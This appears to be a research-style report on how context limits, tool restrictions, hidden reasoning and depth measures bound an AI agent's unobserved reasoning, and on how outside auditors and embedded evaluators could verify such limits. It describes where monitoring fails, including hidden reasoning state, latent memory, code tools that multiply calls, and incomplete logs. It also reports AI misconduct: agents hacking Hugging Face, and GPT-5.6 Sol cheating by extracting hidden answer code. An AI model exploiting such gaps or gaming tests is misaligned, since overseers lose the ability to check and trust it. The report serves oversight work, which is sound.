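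ARC Prize now tests models with two harnesses. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward only the visible notes it chooses to keep. The provider adapter uses context features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and applies compaction, which means replacing a long history with a summary. ARC Prize published these results for GPT-6 Astra, with the cost of each run:

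| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) | 61.5 |

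The gap remained in November. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% with the standard harness, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The standard run cost $24,200, about six times as much as the adapter run. Google's Gemini 4 Argon also scored higher with the adapter, at 97.5% compared with 49.8%, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

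### What else differed between the runs

People usually quote GPT-6 Astra's best score in each harness, 99.9% and 62.7%, but those runs used different reasoning settings. When the setting is the same, the gap between harnesses ranges from 36 to about 80 points. ARC Prize's policy is to report single runs, not averages, so differences of a few points between rows could be due to chance.

The adapter also changes two things at once, keeping hidden reasoning and summarising old history. OpenAI's July experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol did the same. With both settings on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI published no score for either setting alone. Two more runs would have helped separate their effects, one that kept the reasoning but dropped old messages and one that discarded the reasoning but summarised the history.

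The bottom row of the table suggests that kept reasoning is only part of the explanation. With reasoning effort at "none", Astra should have had little or no hidden reasoning to keep, yet it scored 96.7% with the adapter and 35.2% without it. Better handling of the visible history could account for much of that difference. Oddly, Astra also did better in the standard harness with no reasoning effort than with low effort, perhaps because a model with its hidden reasoning switched off does more of its thinking in visible text, which it can keep as notes. That would fit the cost of the run, the highest in the table, but a single run can't establish it.

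OpenAI trains its models with their private reasoning left in the conversation, and its own products also keep it there. A harness that discards the reasoning after every move removes information and also puts the model in a situation it was not trained for. Some of the lost points may be due to this mismatch, and a model trained to rely on its own visible notes might lose fewer.

The software interface varied too. OpenAI ran its July test through its newer interface, with a window of 175,000 tokens instead of 175,000 characters. The change of unit made little difference, because nearly all the text was grids, and OpenAI's tokenizer uses one token per grid character. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older type of interface that lacked features available for Claude. Tools probably didn't affect the Astra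 results, since ARC Prize doesn't let models run code by default and declares any exceptions.

The title of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the contrast. The adapter contains no hints about the games, and the reasoning it preserves is the model's own. Some harnesses do contain game-specific help. Noqta reports that ARC Prize tested one built around particular public games, and that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another with it. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can switch on but rules out harnesses built specifically for the benchmark.

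For someone trying to limit the size of a step, the existence of the gap matters more than its explanation. In the July test, Sol's score nearly tripled even though the context window was about the same size in both set-ups. Context window size is therefore a poor guide to how much connected work an agent can do, because so much depends on what the harness carries from one window to the next.

### Notes, hidden text and latent state

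Readable notes are the easiest kind of memory to oversee. In the standard harness, Astra recorded objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in a shorthand it made up as it played. One note, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", is clear to anyone who knows that P is the player. Another, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", lists changes to two coloured mechanisms. ARC Prize's staff could work out what it meant, but they had the game in front of them. An overseer with thousands of such lines would be slow to notice a strange one. The notes also contain only what the model selected, so they leave out the rest of its reasoning.

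Hidden text is text that the provider can read but the customer can't. ARC Prize says the adapter preserves an "opaque reasoning state" that ARC Prize doesn't see. That state could be raw numbers, or it could be hidden text. In July, OpenAI said that its models write private reasoning messages before they reply or use a tool, and that those messages stay in the conversation. If Astra works the same way, OpenAI can read Astra's memory but ARC Prize can't, at least to the extent that the words still have their usual meanings.

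Latent state is memory held in the network's internal numbers, which nobody can read directly. If it lasts from job to job, the model's opaque serial depth has no fixed limit. The numbers an ordinary transformer saves for attention are not a concern, because anyone with the model and the full text could recreate them. One way to check for extra memory is to delete all the stored numbers, give the model only the text, and see whether it carries on as before.

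The size of Astra's steps in a long game depends on which of these descriptions applies and on who is observing. An OpenAI employee with access to the private messages may be able to read the reasoning at each token. ARC Prize sees the moves and any visible comments, so the reasoning hidden from it can run from the first move to the last.

### Working past the end of the window

An agent that reaches its context limit doesn't have to stop. With compaction, the harness or provider replaces the history with a summary, and the agent continues in the space this frees. If the window holds *W* tokens and each summary takes up *s*, then by the time the agent has filled *n* windows, it has worked through

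$$N = W + (n - 1)(W - s)$$

tokens of new material. With a window of 175,000 tokens and summaries of 5,000, ten windows cover about 1.7 million tokens. The owner of the small firm could ask the agent to compare the contract with years of emails from the supplier, and the agent would never have more than 175,000 tokens in view.

The context window limits how much information an agent can carry from one stretch of work to the next. If only a 5,000-token summary survives, any plan has to fit into it, along with everything else the agent needs to remember. This restriction is much more useful when people can read the summary than when it is hidden, because they can check about ten pages instead of several hundred.

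Other designs avoid the bottleneck by keeping the history outside the model. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness that records events, including the agent's bad moves, in a log file. The agent writes its next plan to a second file, and the harness checks the plan, carries it out and logs the results. The design draws on a research harness called PRO-LONG, which retrieves only the relevant parts of its log. Strands Agents reports that PRO-LONG used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens than two specialised harnesses with similar scores. With a smaller context window, such an agent would need to look things up more often, but it would not lose its history.

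Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a harness in which the model stores memories, writes reusable skills, sets up subagents and revises its own prompt as it plays. By the end of a long run, much of what guides the agent is text and code the model wrote. People can read all of it, so this kind of memory is better for oversight than a hidden summary, if someone has time to review it.

### One call that runs a program

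A tool list specifies what an agent may do, such as search emails, look up an invoice or send a payment, and the harness blocks everything else. This doesn't necessarily keep the steps small. The model has to stop and make a request each time it needs something from outside, but one of the most common tools runs code, and a single request to run code can do a great deal.

Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* gives the example of checking whether 20 employees have stayed within their budgets. Normally, Claude would request each employee's expenses in turn, which takes 20 passes through the model and puts thousands of expense lines in its context. Claude can instead write one script that looks up all 20 employees, filters the results and returns only the people who overspent, so it reads a few lines instead of hundreds of kilobytes of data.

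Each time the script needs an outside tool, Anthropic's interface pauses and sends the request to the developer's software. The 20 lookups therefore still happen one by one, and the developer can count them. But a harness that allows five tool calls per job would permit this job if it counted scripts, since there is only one, and block it if it counted lookups. The same loop would work for 2,000 employees with hardly any change to the script.

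Developers have good commercial reasons to work this way. Anthropic reports that adding code-driven calls to basic search tools improved performance on two search benchmarks by an average of 11% while using 24% fewer input tokens. Anthropic explains in *Advanced tool use* that each ordinary tool request needs a full run of the model, and that the results accumulate in the context whether or not they are useful. OpenAI offers a similar feature that lets GPT-5.6 write programs to process intermediate results and choose the next action. Programs now make some of the decisions that a model would once have made after reading a result, and neither the model nor a person sees what those decisions were based on.

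Ordinary code is less worrying than unseen reasoning of the same length, because a person can read the script and a loop that adds up expenses involves no planning. But code can remove a limit that comes from the network's design. A program of about three lines can square a number and take the remainder 1,000 times almost instantly, which is probably too long a sequence for a single forward pass. Redwood Research's depth measure excludes external software, so the model's measured depth stays the same however much serial work it runs in programs. If the script can call another language model, a single permitted request can start any number of new reasoning steps.

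ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, where Astra could execute its own code in a sandbox, a sealed-off area of the computer. For a maze game with guards, Astra began with a program that found routes. It then added programs for combat, for the guards' patrols, and for checking its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize saw no sign that Astra had tried to break out of the sandbox. Weaker models also gain from running their own code. ARC Prize (2026) gave its first milestone prize for ARC-AGI-3 to Tufa Labs, whose small open model plays by writing and running Python. Tufa Labs later won the year's competition with 72.56%, but that score isn't directly comparable with Astra's because competition entries play a separate, private set of games.

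Code that runs in a sandbox can also save files if the developer allows it, which gives the agent memory outside its context window. A developer who sets a tight context limit may therefore undo it by permitting a code tool.

Anthropic makes developers mark each tool that Claude may call from code, using the "allowed_callers" setting. The small firm could mark the invoice lookup and leave the payment tool unmarked. A script could then read 2,000 invoices, but Claude would have to request each payment directly. Developers can also cut the sandbox off from the internet, limit how long a program may run, and delete its files after each call. These controls limit what a program can reach and how long it runs, but not the reasoning that went into writing it.

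### An AI that only renews prescriptions

Some agents can take far fewer kinds of action than an agent with a code tool. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* lets an AI from the health technology company Doctronic renew routine prescriptions. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that when the AI judges a renewal appropriate, it sends the prescription straight to the patient's pharmacy. A physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the AI can do this alone. After that, reviewers check a random sample of about 10%.

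Doctronic's AI can only renew prescriptions, which limits how much harm one decision can do. It might renew a drug that no longer suits the patient, but it can't start anyone on a new one, however badly it reasons. If its only choice is whether to renew, each decision carries at most one bit of information, far less than a script or an email can carry. But the restriction doesn't reduce how much the model can reason before it decides. It could write ten tokens of reasoning or 100,000, and the prescription would look the same.

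The review stages check results, and simple statistics limit how much they can show. If physicians found no mistakes in the first 250 renewals of one class of drug, the true error rate for that class could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. This figure assumes that later patients resemble the earlier ones, that the physicians notice every error, and that the model stays the same. If the company replaced the model after the 250th renewal, the earlier reviews would provide much less evidence about the new one.

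Counting by class is a sensible precaution, because success with one kind of drug is weak evidence about another. A 10% sample has about an even chance of including at least one of seven bad renewals, and a 90% chance of including at least one of 22. Such a sample may be acceptable for routine renewals, but it would be a poor safeguard if a single bad decision could do great damage.

An overseer who allows so few actions, all of which can do so little harm, may not need to know how large the reasoning step was. But most of the work companies want from agents can't be narrowed like this. The small firm's agent, for example, has to write a reply to the supplier, and the number of possible replies is practically unlimited.

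### What the records would show

An operator can document context limits and tool restrictions more easily than depth or human time, but each kind of record gives only partial information.

| Record | About a context limit | About a tool restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration file | size of the window, and whether the harness keeps state or summarises | permitted tools, and which of them code may call |
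| Call log | length of each input, and any readable notes or summaries | each request, each script and what it returned |
| Outside record | usually nothing | effects such as prescriptions, payments and emails |

ARC Prize publishes its configuration files, which include the model's name, reasoning setting and token limits. These files specify how a run should go, which may differ from what happens. For example, ARC Prize's testing policy limits each run to $10,000, but every GPT-6 Astra run in its published table cost over $17,000, so an auditor who read only the policy would have got the spending wrong. Similarly, if the model can rewrite its harness, the file from the start of the run may not describe the harness at the end.

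Call logs are better evidence if they are complete. ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)* explains that its software trims long outputs and reasoning to keep the record sent to its server with each action within 16 kilobytes, or roughly 4,000 tokens of English. The full responses remain on the computer of whoever ran the test, so an outsider would have to ask for those files as well.

Even a complete log on the customer's side may not show how much reasoning a model carries from one call to the next. With OpenAI's interface, the customer can keep a model's reasoning by sending the identifier of the previous response, and OpenAI restores the reasoning from its own records. The log then contains only a short identifier for that reasoning, whether it is a hundred tokens long or a hundred thousand. The provider could report the size of the restored reasoning without revealing its contents,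 which would at least let an auditor see whether it was growing.

The most useful log of tool use is the one the tool itself keeps. In the budget example, the expenses system would record 20 lookups even if the agent's own log showed only one script. Computation that stays inside the sandbox isn't recorded this way, so an auditor would need the script, its running time and a list of the files it saved. When an action reaches the outside world, other organisations keep records that the developer doesn't control. For example, a pharmacy's records could show that Doctronic's AI had prescribed a drug the patient had never taken before.

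## What an outside auditor would need to check a step limit

An auditor checking a step limit needs records that mostly belong to the developer. On 10 September 2026, Redwood Research proposed a way to verify one measure, opaque serial depth, without showing a company's designs to outsiders.

### Depth reports for unreleased models

Under this proposal, AI companies would regularly publish approximate depths for their near-frontier models, and an outside evaluator would verify the figures. A general-purpose model counts as near-frontier if it is at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. The definition includes research prototypes the company never plans to release. Redwood wants these included so that outside scientists can keep up with new designs, and because a company can drop a hard-to-monitor design more easily early on.

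Ideally, a company would publish the greatest depth among its models in more than trivial use, and the depth of the models its staff use most. It wouldn't have to publish a figure for every model. It would state each depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's depth and publish its method. If it used a shortcut that lowered its own figure, it would apply the same shortcut to the open-weight model. Suppose the company's model has a depth of 13,200 and the open-weight model 4,400, a ratio of 3. If a shortcut could cut a quarter of the operations from both calculations but the company applied it only to its own, the ratio would fall to 2.25 instead of staying at 3.

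Redwood also wants companies to say whether their agents share memories or messages as internal numbers, because a depth figure can miss much of what agents pass to one another in that form. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that companies disclose when they train a shallow model on the output of a deep one, since the shallow model could inherit some of the deep model's dangers.

Each company would also publish a policy on designs that allow much more latent reasoning. The policy would explain how the company recognises these designs, what test results would convince it that people could still monitor the model, and how it weighs monitorability against performance. The company would disclose roughly how much research computing and how many researchers it devotes to these designs. This may be the most useful part of the proposal, because a depth report covers only models that already exist.

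Outside experts would review the company's evidence on monitorability about every six months, see the unredacted results and run their own experiments. One suggested experiment is to take real cases of model misbehavior and look for the largest reasoning steps the model didn't write down. This comes close to measuring step size directly, but only in cases that someone has already caught.

### What interviews can establish

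When an auditor can't see the architecture, Redwood suggests interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false statements to the evaluator. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes an early trial of something similar. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions. The one about step size is that the model does not perform "especially high amounts of computation between producing successive observable tokens", and that Anthropic has no particular reason to think the amount is enough for reasoning about complex behaviour such as sandbagging. It also rules out any variable computation other than the readable chain of thought, presumably including an adjustable number of loops. METR also asked Anthropic to let its own employees read the answers.

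METR then got permission to interview employees who had not seen those answers. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. By publication, METR had interviewed one person, whose account broadly matched the company's.

One interview is weak evidence. If 20 engineers know how a model works and two of them know that the company's answer is wrong, an auditor who interviews one engineer at random has a 10% chance of reaching one of the two. The chance of reaching at least one of them rises to 45% with five interviews and 76% with ten. These figures assume that everyone answers honestly and that the auditor, rather than the company, chooses whom to interview.

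Written follow-up questions were more productive. Anthropic first answered that training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Interviews alone could easily have failed to uncover this, because employees who shared the mistaken belief would have confirmed it in good faith.

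Interviews work best for facts that several people must know for the model to run, such as how many layers it has, whether any of them loop, and whether stored numbers survive from one job to the next. An evaluator can put those facts into a depth formula. Sheffield and colleagues think that existing AI models can calculate a good bound from a description of the architecture, so a company could run this internally and show the evaluator only the result, though the evaluator would still have to trust the description. Interviews are much less useful for quantities that nobody at the company has measured, such as how much reasoning the model does in a single pass.

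Evaluators have often not checked even this much. For its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied on several assurances from OpenAI, including that there was no particular reason to expect the reasoning traces to be harder to monitor than METR would assume. METR said it had not verified these assurances.

A reporting route also works only if employees dare to use it. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Both had led the 2025 paper on chain-of-thought monitorability. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, an engineer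 who knows that a published depth figure is wrong might now hesitate to report it, because such rules protect details of the architecture. An employer could reduce the problem by listing in writing, in advance, which facts employees may give an auditor.

### What embedded evaluators may see and publish

In September 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents acted in ways their developers hadn't intended, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to place outside evaluators inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised to do the same and to give the evaluators access like an employee's. The companies and the evaluators then had to agree on what the evaluators could publish.

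Unnamed sources told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October because they feared that trade secrets would reach rivals. By 8 October, Anthropic had apparently softened its position with some evaluators. It said that evaluators it already knew would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Under either arrangement, companies and evaluators are likely to argue about disclosing a model's depth, because it is both a trade secret and evidence about safety.

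For an earlier evaluation, in June, OpenAI gave METR (2026) access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw chain of thought and answers to a questionnaire. METR did not change its conclusions at OpenAI's request. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with the research groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive, depending on their task. The list includes source code and technical documentation, which would let a competent person calculate a model's depth instead of relying on interviews.

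However, none of the four assignments is to do that. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will study the internals of models during training. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests. Apollo's four-month project is the most relevant to step size, because one of the claims it will assess is that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempt at subversion. A large unseen step would be a good reason to doubt that claim.

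Apollo's terms would complicate Redwood's method. Apollo can't publish anything it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so, according to the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes. An evaluator who had confirmed a depth figure only through interviews would therefore need OpenAI to attest to it before publishing it. Still, a public refusal to attest to a single ratio would be informative.

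OpenAI also decides which employees Apollo may speak to and can withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Critics in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) argue that this falls far short of the access Altman promised. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would defeat the purpose of a confidential reporting route. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

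### What the EU code and the US accord ask for

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as OpenAI has, must send a Model Report to the EU's AI Office by the time a model reaches the market. According to The Next Web, the report contains evaluations, mitigations, reports from external evaluators, and five randomly selected samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. A company could include a depth figure, but none of these items requires one. Five samples are also too few to enforce a limit, because they have only about a 10% chance of including a fault that affects 2% of answers. And because the report isn't due until a model reaches the market, it wouldn't cover a prototype that stays inside the company.

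In September 2026, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary, one-page agreement. They pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), but the accord does not explain how the reviews should work.

On 3 December the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also announce by then how they plan to introduce internal controls. They committed to minimum standards for these controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by the same date. The controls are meant to keep models from accessing computer systems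 in unexpected ways, so they may cover tool restrictions. The announcement sets no limit on depth, tokens, context or human time.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that OpenAI supports, would make embedded evaluators mandatory, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). A legal right of entry would give auditors more power, but someone would still have to decide what they should measure.

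### Whether auditing is premature

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the investigation of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, worries that talk of verifying and auditing puts "the cart before the horse". In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. She sees value in auditing but thinks new evidence is needed more. She argues that outside investigators should publish as much of it as they can, so that scientists can draw their own conclusions, competitors can copy what works, and everyone can see which evaluators are good.

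Her objection also applies to step limits, especially those stated in human minutes, where the result depends heavily on whose time the testers measure and how hard they push the model. Even if a depth of 10,000 were perfectly verified, readers still wouldn't know whether it was safe. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, whom Rubio-Licht interviewed, says evaluation could become "a checkbox exercise" without measurement standards, clear responsibilities and a duty to fix faults.

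A step limit is much more specific than a claim that a model is unlikely to escape control. By checking even a rough depth figure before training, an auditor would detect the change that worries researchers most, a switch to latent reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any closed model that reasons in text were more than twice as deep as the deepest open one, whereas latent reasoning can increase depth a thousandfold.

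If audits begin only after a company has adopted latent reasoning, outsiders won't have a baseline for comparison, and disputes over what counts as readable may continue until someone has to report a number.

Auditors would do better to start with depth and the limits that software can count, and to treat tests in human minutes as research for now. Cotra's approach would improve the depth reports too. If a company published its number of layers and loops, anyone could redo the calculation. Publishing only a ratio would protect the company's secrets, but readers would have to rely on the auditor.

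### An invented audit

Suppose a developer sells an agent that handles supply contracts. The developer claims that each step is limited to ten minutes of human work, 4,000 tokens, a depth of 10,000 operations, 32,000 tokens of context and three tools (email search, invoice lookup and code execution). An auditor gets two weeks on site.

An auditor would first need to know where a step starts and ends. Suppose the developer defines a step as one call to the model, and its staff can read the chain of thought but customers can't. If the model's depth is 8,800, the longest unread stretch is 8,800 operations for staff but could reach 35 million for a customer, so the audit report has to specify which reader its figure applies to.

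The auditor must also know that the model under test is the one customers get. Cryptographic proof is possible in principle, but Anthropic's released prototype uses about 72 times as much computing per chip as ordinary operation, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). This auditor settles for comparing the model files' identification codes and trusts that the servers load the files they list.

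| Limit | Records to ask for | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | length of every response, and the servers' own token count | developer, or the cloud company that runs its servers |
| 32,000 tokens of context | harness settings, and the full input for a sample of calls | developer |
| Three tools | permitted list, every script, and each tool's own log | developer, and customers for email and invoices |
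| Depth of 10,000 | model configuration, source code, and the history of the loop setting | developer |
| Ten human minutes | test questions, all human attempts, and the model's answers | developer, or a contractor that ran the tests |

The call log lists 10 million responses in a month, averaging 2,500 tokens, and none exceeds 4,000. A program can check every line, so the main risk is that lines are missing. The log adds up to 25 billion tokens, but the servers recorded 31 billion. The other 6 billion might come from harmless retries, or from an internal version of the agent with no cap. Gaps like this do occur. Reuters reported that when METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face incident, they received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

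The auditor also counts how many responses stop at exactly 4,000 tokens and resume in the next call. If 30% do, the cap is cutting long steps into pieces without producing a useful intermediate result at each break. The auditor still has to trust that the developer has disclosed all its servers.

With a context limit of 32,000 tokens, a 25,000-token contract and a 4,000-token response leave only 3,000 for instructions and notes, so the developer has a motive to store information outside the context. The settings file might not show this, so the auditor picks 200 jobs at random and restarts each one halfway through from the recorded text alone. If the original agent uses a delivery date that isn't in the recorded text, and the restarted agent can't supply it, there is another store of memory. If all 200 jobs pass, the fault could still affect up to about 1.5% of jobs, at 95% confidence. The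 auditor also has to trust that the developer didn't switch off any extra memory for the test.

**Tools.** The list of three tools is accurate, but a script that can reach the developer's own model could turn one permitted request into 50 further calls of 4,000 tokens each, or 200,000 tokens in all. The auditor reads the network rules and runs a script that tries to make such a call. The auditor can check email searches and invoice lookups against customers' own logs, but for work inside the sandbox, the auditor has only the scripts the developer saved. The auditor also has to trust that every customer's sandbox follows the rules that were tested.

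The configuration file shows 50 layers, a width of 16,384 and two loops. With 32,000 tokens of context, Redwood's formula gives a depth of 50 × 2 × 88, or 8,800, which is within the limit. A third loop would raise it to 13,200. The claim therefore depends on the number of loops, which an engineer might be able to change in seconds, and the file shows only the current number.

The auditor asks for the history of the loop setting and, in separate interviews, asks engineers whether anyone has run the model with three loops. The source code should show whether the loops share storage, because sharing could make the depth grow with every token. If one engineer remembers a week with three loops and the history doesn't show it, the auditor has a serious finding, but terms like Apollo's might prevent its publication without the developer's attestation. Even if nobody remembers such a run, the auditor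 still has to trust that the history is complete.

The developer supports its limit of ten minutes of human time with a test in which the model had a no-CoT horizon of three minutes. But if success falls with length as steeply as in the earlier example with horizons of 60 and 12 minutes, this model would correctly answer about 26% of ten-minute questions and 12% of 30-minute ones without writing anything down. Its horizon would have to be about three seconds for its success rate on ten-minute questions to be only 1%.

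To check the human times, the auditor needs people to complete 20 successful attempts at each of 50 ten-minute questions, which takes about 167 hours. Scoring the model takes more judgement, because the auditor must decide how to count attempts in which it cheats. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on whole tasks, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that revealed the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

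The auditor also needs to know whether the developer left out questions on which the model did well, and whether more training would have raised the score. If the developer allows fine-tuning, the auditor can investigate the effect of more training, but only the developer knows every question it tried. The auditor can report how often the model answered these 50 questions after a stated amount of training. Neither the developer's records nor the auditor's tests can establish that every step contains at most ten minutes of human reasoning.
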